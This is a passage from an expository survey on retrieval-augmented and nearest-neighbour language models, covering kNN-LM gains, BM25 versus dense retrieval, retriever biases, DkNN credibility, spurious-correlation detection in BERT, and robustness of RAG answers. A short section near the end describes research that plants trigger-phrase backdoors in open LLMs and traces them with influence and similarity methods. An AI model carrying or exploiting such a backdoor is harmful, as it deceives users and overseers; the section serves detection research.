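A fixed interpolation weight λ gives good neighbours too little influence and bad ones too much. Drozdov and colleagues found that the lookup helped most when the top neighbour was very similar to the query, so they let λ depend on that similarity. They sorted the validation queries by the similarity of their top neighbour, split them into 32 equal groups and tuned λ separately for each group. At test time, the top neighbour's similarity determines which λ the model uses.

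The method lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50, but only from 18.05 to 18.03 after the overlapping text was removed. The improvement on books was also small (43.93 to 43.58). On Wikipedia, the method seems to work mostly by recognising near-copies and giving them more weight.

Drozdov and colleagues also grouped queries by TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in two texts without a neural network and gives rare words more weight. Applied to the last 32 tokens of each context, it gave a perplexity of 15.54, almost as good as the learned vectors. When the system retrieved only one neighbour, TF-IDF did better than the learned vectors, with a validation perplexity of 16.38 against 16.63.

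### Word matching in RETRO

RETRO feeds retrieved chunks of text into the network. It normally finds them with a dense retriever, which represents each text as a learned vector. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) trained a version of RETRO with about 630 million parameters. For each 64-token chunk, they compared the improvement from retrieval with two measures of similarity. The improvement had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the share of tokens in common and 0.33 with the closeness of the vectors.

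Both measures compare the retrieved text with the chunk the model was about to predict, rather than with the query. The result therefore shows that retrieval helps most when the retrieved text contains the words that come next, which is unsurprising for a model that can copy. The two measures also correlate with each other, at 0.46. A standard software licence, for example, would share tokens with its stored copies, lie close to them in vector space and be easy to predict from them. A correlation cannot show whether the shared tokens or the closeness in vector space causes the improvement, or whether retrieval would still help if the wording changed but the meaning did not.

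Doostmohammadi and colleagues then did something more informative and replaced the dense search with BM25. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, counting rare words for more and giving less and less credit for each repetition. It also reduces the credit in long documents, and it uses no learned representation, so a synonym earns nothing. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives the formula:

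$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in document $d$, IDF is larger for rarer words, and avgdl is the average document length. Doostmohammadi and colleagues used $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$. With these settings, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count only 1.74 times as much as one.

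| How RETRO finds its chunks | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 |
| Dense vectors | 10.87 |
| Dense vectors, with BM25 reordering the top 1,000 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

BM25 lowered perplexity by nearly 18% compared with dense retrieval, although the network had trained with dense neighbours. (The paper reports 13.7% because it divides the same drop by 14.00, the perplexity without retrieval.) The two methods also found very different evidence, with only 22% of BM25's top four chunks appearing in the dense retriever's top 1,000.

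This does not make BM25 the better retriever in general, because text that continues in the same words lowers perplexity, while a search for facts may need a passage that states them in different words. *RARE* (2026) measured how much of the information needed for a question appears in the top 10 results. On general Wikipedia text, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large found 93% and BM25 found 65%. On legal, financial and patent documents, which resemble one another closely, text-embedding-3-large's lead shrank to 6–12 percentage points.

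### Rare contexts and rare words

If a name appears five times in the training data, a datastore keeps all five occurrences, while a network may not retain the name. Explicit memory therefore seems most useful for rare things, but Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* that this belief conflates rare contexts with rare words. A common word such as "the" can follow a phrase that nobody has written before, and a rare name can follow a common phrase such as "born in".

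Nishida and colleagues counted how often each word to be predicted occurred in the datastore and, separately, how often the one to five tokens before it occurred. The two counts were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.01. They used GPT2-XL, a 2019 model whose training text left out Wikipedia, and a datastore of about 117 million tokens from WikiText-103. They also rebuilt the test set from articles with many rare word sequences. Retrieval lowered perplexity by 25% on the original test set but by only 9% on the new one.

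Rare contexts brought no special advantage, since the neighbours' probabilities and the network's followed much the same pattern however common the context was. For rare target words the neighbours did worse than the network. Their average probability for the right word was lower for words with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences in the datastore, and much lower below 1,000. Nishida and colleagues give these examples, retrieving 1,024 neighbours each time:

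| Right word | Occurrences in datastore | Neighbours' probability | Network's probability | Searches that found the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

For words with fewer than 10 occurrences, fewer than half of the searches found the right word at all, so the neighbours usually gave it no probability. In one passage about the operating system FreeBSD, the three nearest contexts were followed by "the", "Perl" and "a". For most entries for such rare words, the nearest neighbour was an entry for a different word.

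Compression adds to the problem. To save space, the system cut each 1,600-number key into 64 pieces and replaced each piece with the most similar of 256 standard ones. The resulting error was larger for rare words, but its correlation with the lookup's benefit across words was only −0.20. Rare words also have sparser neighbourhoods, so even this weak correlation may not be due to compression. A run with uncompressed keys would have tested this directly.

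Nishida and colleagues conclude that the kNN-LM does not improve predictions for rare words. This is true of their average probability, but perplexity on those words could still improve. Suppose a rare word occurs twice, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 while the neighbours give it 0 and 0.2. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives 0.45 and 0.051. The average falls from 0.30 to 0.25, but the geometric mean, which determines perplexity, rises from 0.02 to 0.15. A failed search lowers the right word's probability by at most a quarter, while a successful one can multiply a tiny probability many times. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages can differ, but they do not report perplexity by word frequency.

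### Passages that differ in one respect

RAG systems usually search with a dense retriever trained to match questions with passages. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested what such retrievers prefer by building pairs of passages from Wikipedia articles with labelled facts. They knew which sentence answered each of 250 questions, so they could change one feature of a passage and leave the answer in place.

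For the question "When was Seyhun born?", two passages gave the same dates, but one called the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". In other pairs, one passage was the answer sentence alone and the other added the rest of the article, or the answer sentence came at the start of one passage and at the end of the other. The retrievers consistently gave higher scores to the exact name, the shorter passage and the earlier answer. They also gave higher scores to passages that repeated the name.

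Fayyaz and colleagues report these preferences as t-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. The t-statistic for the exact-name preference was 14.4 for Contriever-MSMARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, two widely used retrievers from before 2024. Over 250 pairs, these values mean average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. The preference is therefore large relative to its variation across pairs, but the t-statistics do not measure how many places a passage would move in a real ranking.

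One test combined the preferences. One passage repeated the name from the question and added a sentence about it that did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences on either side. Dragon+ chose the passage with the answer in 1.2% of cases, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger 2025 model, did so in 8.0%. The test is deliberately unfair, because few real documents put a sentence about a video game's publisher in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town. It shows that several weak cues together can outweigh the answer, but it does not measure how often retrievers miss the answer in ordinary use.

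Rewriting the question may help less than it appears to. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) reused the pairs with six retrievers, none newer than 2023, and had Gemma-3-12B rephrase each question. The average t-statistic fell by 54%, from 8.7 to 4.0. But the correlation between a passage's score and the position of its answer more than quadrupled, and the correlation with shared words rose slightly from 0.43. They attribute much of the apparent improvement to noisier scores, which lower a t-statistic without making a retriever less sensitive to the feature.

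At least one of these preferences comes largely from the training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight networks on questions whose answers were all at the beginning, middle or end of documents, or were spread evenly. In every network, the retriever came to favour the position where its training answers had been. Spreading the answers evenly reduced the sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. For ModernBERT-base, the gap between the best and worst positions shrank from 43% of the best score (after training on early answers) to 9%, and the average score rose from 0.466 to 0.516.

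Position is a spurious correlation here. Yu and colleagues changed only the training data, so their result supports a causal claim, which a survey of existing retrievers could not. Other preferences may have similar origins. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) lists findings that retrievers favour formal writing and text that a language model can predict easily.

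### Newer embedding models

Embedding models, which produce the vectors used for retrieval, have grown from about a hundred million parameters to many billions, and the larger ones handle some of these cases much better. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence that used much the same words but had a different meaning. A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, both from 2025, were almost perfect when the third sentence changed a name or other entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

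The same difficulty is more acute for computer code, because changing a single symbol can break a program. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) uses queries that describe a task in words and a collection that contains both a correct program and slightly altered copies that do not work. The models could barely distinguish the working code from the broken code. At least one altered copy outscored the correct program for 67% of queries with Gemini Embedding 2 and 78% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the typical gap in scores was only 0.002. Most queries had several altered copies, so the rate at which an individual copy outscored the correct program is more informative, and it was 44%.

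Word overlap does not fully explain how newer retrievers behave. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested ten systems on searches for classical Arabic poems and measured how adding an explanation changed overlap with the right poem and search success. Word overlap predicted success better than vector similarity only for BM25. For dense models, vector similarity was the better predictor, even after excluding the model that had supplied the vectors. On one of the two datasets, better models also depended less on shared words, but that trend rests on nine models and did not appear on the other.

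A retriever may even respond to an answer that is not in the query but is probable according to its own network. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, wrote pairs of one-sentence passages that differed only in the answer. One gave the answer recorded in a database of facts, and the other gave a different answer of the same type. They also measured how much more probability the retriever's network assigned to the recorded answer than to the other when it was given neither passage. In all eight retrievers, this difference correlated positively with the advantage of the passage containing the recorded answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DPR, a 2020 model, to 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They were weaker but still positive, from 0.13 to 0.30, when the passage with the recorded answer stated the wrong relation.

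These numbers cover only single-token answers that the network already favoured. A famous name might also both strengthen the prediction and raise the retrieval score, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other. If a stronger prediction does raise the score, a passage that seems to support an answer independently may have ranked highly partly because the retriever had already predicted that answer. A reader could not detect this by comparing the query with the passage.

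### When shared wording is the right signal

Words shared between the query and its neighbours can help prediction. If someone is halfway through quoting a line of a poem, the best possible neighbour is a stored copy of that line, and a paraphrase would be useless. The same is true of standard legal clauses, error messages and repeated passages of code. Much of the kNN-LM's gain on WikiText-103 seems to come from repetition of this kind. The improvement in prediction is real, and it is unusually easy to explain because the reader can see the repeated text. But it is poor evidence that the model will do well on text that repeats nothing.

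In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the name in a question has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. A passage about a different architect can't answer a question about Seyhun's birth, but a passage that repeats his name may not answer it either. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers overvalue the exact spelling of names. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports that these retrievers also often perform poorly on less common entities because they contain too little information about them. Yamada and colleagues gave the retriever extra vectors for entities, which improved its accuracy on three datasets.

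Brevity and position are easier to judge. A passage's length doesn't affect whether it states the right birth date, though a short passage may be more convenient to read.

### Reading a neighbour that shares only wording

Suppose a kNN-LM retrieves a neighbour that seems to share only a phrase with the query. The reader can calculate how much probability the neighbour added, but can only hypothesise that the phrase made it close. A developer can test this hypothesis by rewording the phrase in the query, recomputing the query's vector and checking whether its distance from the neighbour grows.

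Whether the neighbour supports the answer depends on how strongly the words it shares with the query determine what comes next. Eight words of a quotation are usually enough to determine it, but "from pit to" is not. In a RAG system, a passage that shares a name with the question may well be about the right person, but the reader has to check that it states the fact needed to answer the question.

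Poor neighbours are also weak evidence that the datastore contains nothing better, since nearly half of the searches that needed "FreeBSD" returned no entries for it.

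## Using nearest neighbours to find spurious correlations in classifiers

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a developer can count how many of an input's nearest training examples have the predicted label. These examples may also reveal a spurious correlation. If a network has learned to associate colour words with the label "contradiction", it may place sentences about colours close together, and a developer who reads the neighbours of a wrong prediction could notice the colour words they share.

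### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced DkNN, which checks a trained network against its training data at every layer. Each layer turns the input into a new vector. In an image network, early layers typically represent simple shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into parts of objects.

DkNN first runs every training example through the network and stores its vector from each layer, together with its label. For a new input $x$, it finds the $k$ training examples with the closest vectors at each layer $\lambda$ and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine similarity and set $k$ to 75. For each possible label $j$, the method then counts the neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label:

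$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\right|$$

A low count means that the training data support the label. To judge how low is low enough, DkNN computes the same count for several hundred labelled examples that the network did not train on, using their correct labels. If $A$ is the list of these calibration counts, the support for label $j$ is the share of them that are at least as high as the new input's count:

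$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the highest $p_j$ and reports that value as the prediction's credibility. It also reports a confidence, which is one minus the second-highest $p_j$.

Suppose a three-layer network classifies a film review, DkNN finds five neighbours in each layer, and 12 of the 15 are positive. Three neighbours then count against "positive" and 12 against "negative". If 40 of 100 calibration reviews have at least three neighbours against their correct labels, and two have at least 12, DkNN predicts "positive" with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.98. The credibility means that this review's support is quite ordinary, since 40% of the calibration reviews had at least as many neighbours against their correct labels. It does not mean that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right.

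On three image datasets, DkNN was about as accurate as the original networks, and it assigned low credibility to inputs unlike the training data. When a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters, DkNN's average credibility was 6%, while the network's average probability for its chosen digit was 33%.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate why a ResNet image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented the error as racial bias. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. This suggested that the ball had contributed to the error, so Papernot and McDaniel cropped it out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket".

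The cropping is better evidence than the neighbours. The search covered only images labelled "basketball", so it would have returned basketball pictures whatever had caused the prediction. Cropping the image changed the prediction, although it may also have removed some background. This result does not rule out an effect of skin colour, and Papernot and McDaniel say the two explanations may be complementary.

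### When the neighbours agree on the wrong label

Credibility measures whether the neighbours agree, but not why they are close. If the network's vectors reflect a director's name, as in the earlier Spielberg example, nearly all the neighbours may agree on the wrong label, and DkNN would give that label high credibility.

An attacker can produce the same kind of agreement on purpose. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) showed that someone who knows the network and its training data can make small changes to an image that move its vectors towards examples of another class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, such changes lowered DkNN's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%. For one altered 6, most neighbours in the first layer still had the right label but almost every neighbour in the last layer had the wrong one, so a user who saw only the last layer's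 neighbours would have found strong support for the mistake.

Most of the altered images had low credibility, but rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 still let through 28% of the successful attacks and reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless consider credibility a more robust warning sign than a network's probabilities.

### Word importance from neighbour agreement

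Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used DkNN to find out which words in an input mattered. They defined conformity, $c(x,y)$, as the share of neighbours that carry the predicted label $y$. They then deleted one word at a time and measured how much conformity fell:

$$g(w_i)=c(x,y)-c(x_{-i},y)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without word $w_i$. If 90% of the neighbours are labelled "contradiction" when the sentence includes "nobody", and 30% are when the word is removed, the importance of "nobody" is 0.6. The usual version of this test instead measures how much the network's own probability falls when the word is removed.

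They applied both versions to a recurrent network trained on SNLI. Replacing its final step with a neighbour vote hardly changed its accuracy (81.2% to 81.0%). For 15 of the words that Gururangan and colleagues had found to go with particular labels, they calculated the word's average importance rank in sentences with that label, where 1 is the most important word. These are five of them:

| Word | Label it goes with | Rank by conformity | Rank by the network's probability |
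|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tall | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| animal | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| no | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| outside | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 words higher and tied on "nobody". Wallace and colleagues conclude that conformity may help identify biases a model has learned. But a high rank does not show that the network uses a word wrongly, since removing "no" from a sentence often changes the right answer too. In a more revealing example, the network wrongly predicted "entailment" for a premise describing a man in a blue shirt and the hypothesis "a man is wearing a black shirt". The most important word was "wearing", although the colour decides the answer.

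Conformity can also miss important words. If a review praises a film in four ways, deleting any one of them leaves most of the neighbours in place, so no word gets a high score. The score describes the neighbour vote, which can respond differently from the network's own output to the same deletion, as the table shows.

Counting the neighbours' labels helped to locate artefacts, but reading the retrieved sentences did not. Wallace and colleagues report finding no neighbours that a person could interpret, either for SNLI or for SST, a set of film-review sentences.

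### Colour words and negation in BERT's neighbours

Two years later, Rajani, Krause and colleagues did find patterns by reading neighbours in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). They trained BERT-base (110 million parameters) on 1,666 sentence pairs from SNLI. Each pair's key was a vector from the last layer, with every coordinate standardised, and they searched for neighbours using squared Euclidean distance.

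One premise described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis was "A man's feet are not touching the ground." BERT predicted "contradiction" instead of the correct label, "entailment". The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all mentioned colours, such as purple shorts and black boots. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT associated colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which alters an input many times to estimate how each word affects the prediction. LIME also gave the colour words high importance.

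Four neighbours are weak evidence of a correlation in the data. SNLI's image captions often mention clothing, so many neutral and entailed pairs may mention colours as well. Establishing the correlation would require counting colour words under each label. LIME provides separate evidence that the colours affected the prediction, but only for this input.

BERT was then trained on an augmented version of the data with 8,330 pairs. Crowd workers had produced it by making the smallest edits that would change each pair's label, which should weaken the link between incidental words and labels. BERT now labelled the jumping man example correctly. But the example's four nearest neighbours were now entailments with negated hypotheses, such as "The man and woman are not sitting", so the correct answer may have depended on another surface pattern.

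Augmentation also introduced an error. BERT had correctly labelled the hypothesis "One man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not" as neutral, but after augmentation it predicted "contradiction". All four of the nearest hypotheses contained "not". Three were labelled "contradiction". The fourth was plainly mislabelled as "entailment", since people were looking under microscopes in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

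For this pattern, Rajani and colleagues also gave figures for the whole dataset. The share of training examples with "not" had risen from about 37% to 60%, and accuracy on entailment examples with negation was 10% lower after training on the augmented data. This makes the case for "not" stronger than the case for colours. However, the rise does not itself show a spurious correlation, because a word can become more common without becoming more closely tied to one label. Comparing the fall in accuracy with the change on entailment examples without negation would show whether the problem was specific to "not".

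### Frequently retrieved examples and planted label errors

Rajani and colleagues tested whether BERT depends on the examples that the search returns. They found the training examples that were most often among the 16 nearest neighbours of others, removed the top 10% and retrained BERT from scratch, repeating the experiment with three random seeds. Performance fell by 4.6% on average, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number of random examples. When they removed 30%, performance fell by a further 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

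The researchers say this verifies that a prediction for a specific example is highly correlated with its neighbours. The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that frequently retrieved examples matter more than average to the model as a whole. These hubs may simply be typical examples that any model would need. To test a single prediction, the researchers would have to remove that input's own neighbours and check whether its label changed. A later section covers such removal tests in larger models.

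Neighbours worked well for finding label errors. Rajani and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 training examples and trained BERT on the result. For each validation example, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training example, and flagged that training example if the two differed. Precision was 0.84 and recall was 0.73, so they found roughly 120 of the 167 planted errors and wrongly flagged about 23 other examples. Ranking the examples by how badly BERT fitted them, a common alternative, required checking about 65% of the training set to find as many errors.

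Random labelling errors are easy to catch because the examples around them mostly have the right labels, so the network's prediction tends to disagree with the wrong label. A spurious correlation is harder to catch because it affects many examples in the same way. If colour words go with "contradiction" throughout the training data, the nearest example's label will often match the network's wrong prediction, and this method will not flag the error.

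### Testing whether neighbours resist shortcuts

Rajani and colleagues also claim that a vote among nearest neighbours can resist some spurious correlations because it can draw finer boundaries between labels than the network's last layer. They therefore kept the network's answer when its probability was above a threshold and used the neighbours' answer otherwise.

They tested the combination on HANS, a 2019 set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which three shortcuts often fail. The lexical overlap shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. For example, "The banker is in a tall building" contains every word of "the banker is tall" but does not entail it. The subsequence shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a continuous run of words from the premise, and the constituent shortcut is to do so whenever the hypothesis is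 a complete grammatical unit within the premise. The models had trained on ANLI, a set of about 163,000 pairs that people wrote to be difficult for earlier models.

| Accuracy on HANS (%) | BERT alone | BERT with neighbours | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Not entailed, lexical overlap | 23.3 | 25.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 30.6 | 30.6 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
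| Not entailed, constituent | 18.2 | 24.6 | 52.7 | 54.7 |

The neighbours made BERT answer "entailment" less often in general, without making it better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs rose from 18.2% to 24.6%, but its overall accuracy did not change. Since half the pairs in HANS are entailed, its accuracy on that half must have fallen, from about 81% to 78%. Rajani and colleagues also chose the switching threshold on other HANS pairs, so the gain on the constituent pairs came after some tuning for this test.

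RoBERTa improved on all three subsets, but by at most 2 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Accuracy rose more on ANLI, from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. Neighbours can correct some uncertain predictions, but the HANS results provide little evidence that they correct the ones caused by shortcuts.

The neighbour vote uses vectors from the same network, so any bias the network has learned can affect the distances. If BERT has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, pairs that share many words will tend to lie close together, and most such pairs in the training data may well be entailed. Standardising the coordinates does not remove this bias.

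Because the neighbour search shares BERT's bias, its results can help diagnose that bias, but they are unreliable for correcting it. A search without the bias would not reveal it.

### Highlighting words inside retrieved examples

Someone reading the retrieved examples still has to work out which of their many shared features matters. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tried to make this easier by highlighting words in the examples. They retrieved training examples either by Euclidean distance between BERT's vectors or by an approximate influence function, which a later section explains. They then used gradients to estimate which words in those examples mattered most for the prediction.

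Their first test used IMDB film reviews that contained a numerical rating, such as "8/10". They checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five top words for a review. Their second test used HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled "entailment". They checked whether the top word in the retrieved training pair appeared in both of its sentences, which would point to lexical overlap.

| Method | Rating found (%) | Shared word found (%) |
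|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Highlighting words in the input only | 64.0 | not applicable |
| Nearest neighbours with highlighted words | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Influential examples with highlighted words | 98.0 | 37.9 |

Highlighting words in a HANS input cannot reveal the overlap shortcut, because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Ordinary training pairs share only some words, so if the shared words stand out, this suggests that the classifier relies on overlap. Nearest neighbours did much better than influential examples on this test. Some of the advantage may come from retrieval alone, since any highlighting method is more likely to pick a shared word in pairs that have many of them.

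Simpler highlighting sometimes beat the combination. With a different gradient method, highlighting the input revealed the rating in 78% of reviews, compared with 53% for nearest neighbours with highlighted words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had also chosen the test reviews because they contained ratings. They say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a validation set in which the artefact causes visible problems.

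They also planted artefacts in IMDB reviews, such as particular first names that appeared only in positive reviews, and asked nine graduate students to find them. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try new inputs on the model. Those who saw only influential training examples identified 3.7% of the artefacts, and most gave up early. Highlighted words in the input raised this to 31.6%, and highlighted words in influential examples raised it to 47.0%. The study was small and did not test nearest neighbours, but it suggests that people struggle to find a planted pattern when they see whole examples without being shown what to look for.

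### From a suspected pattern to a tested one

Retrieved examples can suggest a pattern, and counting words can show that the pattern correlates with a label in the training data. To show that the model uses the pattern, a researcher has to change it in an input and observe the prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for most of the artefacts they found.

| Suspected pattern | Change to the input | Predictions that changed |
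|---|---|---|
| Rating in a film review | replaced with its opposite, so 1 became 9 | 34% |
| "white" in a tweet | masked | 33.3% |
| "!" in a tweet | masked | 7.6% |
| "Is X the same as Y?" | reworded as "Is X and Y the same?" | 10% |
| "Is X the same as Y?" | reworded as "Is X different from Y?" | 23% |

Masking a random word in a tweet changed 1.8% of the toxicity predictions, so the exclamation mark had a real effect. The result for "white" is harder to interpret because the word can be part of an insult, so removing it may change the right label. The two rewordings of the question avoid this problem because their right answers are known. The first keeps the meaning, so it should change no predictions, and the second reverses the meaning, so it should change all of them. Retrieved examples led to this test because the most influential training questions often had the same structure as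 the question that BERT got wrong.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both stages. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, for example one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Statistical tests then select the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and *UNMASK* measures the change in the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern.

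On MNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa only six, although both models had trained on the same data. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis "never" or "no", even though the pattern raised the odds of its associated label about tenfold. On two film-review datasets, BERT did not depend on any of the 13 tested words individually. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not reliably show what a particular model has learned.

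In a manual check of 100 of their edits, six had changed the correct label. An edit can also alter something other than the target pattern, and several patterns often had to be removed at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. The method finds only patterns that someone can write as a program, which excludes topic and style. Neighbours could in principle help find patterns of topic or style, but a person would have to recognise them.

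The most effective of several training methods used the confirmed patterns to reduce BERT's reliance on shortcuts, which raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. This gain is far larger than any Rajani and colleagues reported on HANS, but it is not directly comparable with the results of their neighbour vote because the training data differed.

### Planted correlations in larger language models

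BERT and RoBERTa are small models from 2018 and 2019. In newer models, researchers often plant a pattern in the fine-tuning data so that they know which examples taught it. One common version is a backdoor, a trigger phrase that always comes with a harmful reply. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted one in Llama2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B. The unwanted behaviour appeared in at least 99.2% of tests, compared with 0% after fine-tuning on clean data, which shows that the models used the trigger. The paper's tracing method also scores individual words within a training example, so it can identify the trigger phrase as well as the example that contains it.

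Nearest neighbours can find such examples, but apparently only if the query contains the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested representation similarity, which ranks training examples by the closeness of their vectors. It scored 0.49 with triggered queries and 0.08 with clean ones, while random ranking scored 0.11. The triggered score varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.28. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that representation similarity stayed relatively accurate as the number of different triggers grew. A developer who has seen the harmful reply can therefore often trace it, but the neighbours of ordinary inputs would not help.

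A trigger is also easier to find than most spurious correlations because it is a fixed phrase that occurs only in the planted examples. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted broader correlations in mathematics, instruction-following and question-answering tasks, at strengths of 10% and 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. The researchers did not test whether neighbours could reveal these correlations.

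*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies errors caused by spurious correlations, such as a model stating the wrong nationality for a person because of their name. As the planted correlation became stronger, the models made such errors with high confidence, and detectors based on confidence or on the models' internal states failed to identify them. The paper did not test DkNN's credibility, which also depends on internal vectors and so may well fail in the same way.

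The paper also proves a related result for kernel methods, which, like a neighbour vote, predict from similarity to training examples. In a simplified model of the data, any kernel method that generalises well must rely on the spurious correlation. A degenerate kernel method can instead memorise the training examples, which makes errors trivial to detect, but it predicts poorly on new cases.

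## How answers respond when retrieved passages are changed or removed

In a RAG system, an experimenter can reword, add or remove retrieved passages and see whether the answer changes. Papernot and McDaniel ran a test of this kind when they cropped a photograph. Unlike a list of sources, such a test can show that a passage affected the answer.

### Same content, different appearance

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, tested whether models give the same answer when a passage looks different but has the same content. They call a feature spurious if changing it doesn't alter the passage's meaning, whether or not the feature was correlated with particular answers in training. Their framework, SURE, makes 13 kinds of changes, which fall into five groups.

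| Group | Changes to the passage |
|---|---|
| Style | simpler wording, or more complex wording |
| Source | a paraphrase by another language model, or by the model under test |
| Logic | sentences in random order, in reverse, or in an order that a language model chose |
| Format | JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown |
| Metadata | an added timestamp, or an added link to Wikipedia or Twitter |

One study used 1,000 questions from real users. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 could answer 500 of them without any passage ("known" questions) and failed on the other 500. For each question, a retriever fetched 100 Wikipedia passages, which were given to the models one at a time.

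To keep the content fixed, Yang and colleagues used a language model to check that the original passage and the new version entailed each other, and discarded pairs that failed in either direction. They also required the new version to contain the answer string if and only if the original did. About 79,000 of the 100,000 pairs passed for style and 99,000 for format. Sentence order is a borderline case because reversing the sentences in a passage can put a pronoun before the name it refers to.

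The robustness rate is the share of pairs in which the answer is right both times or wrong both times. Let $Y$ be 1 if a response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ be the responses to the original and altered versions of pair $i$:

$$\text{RR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[Y(y_i)=Y(\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

For Mistral, 7,766 of the style pairs had a known question and a passage containing the answer. With simpler wording, about 569 answers went from right to wrong and about 596 went from wrong to right, so

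$$\text{RR}=\frac{7766-569-596}{7766}\approx 85.0\%$$

The wording changed the result for about one pair in seven, but accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.4% because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. A developer who compared only the two accuracies would have missed these changes.

These are some of the results for known questions and passages that contain the answer, in percentages of pairs:

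| Change | Mistral-7B: RR | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Llama-3.1-8B: RR | Right → wrong | Wrong → right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler wording | 85.0 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 83.0 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
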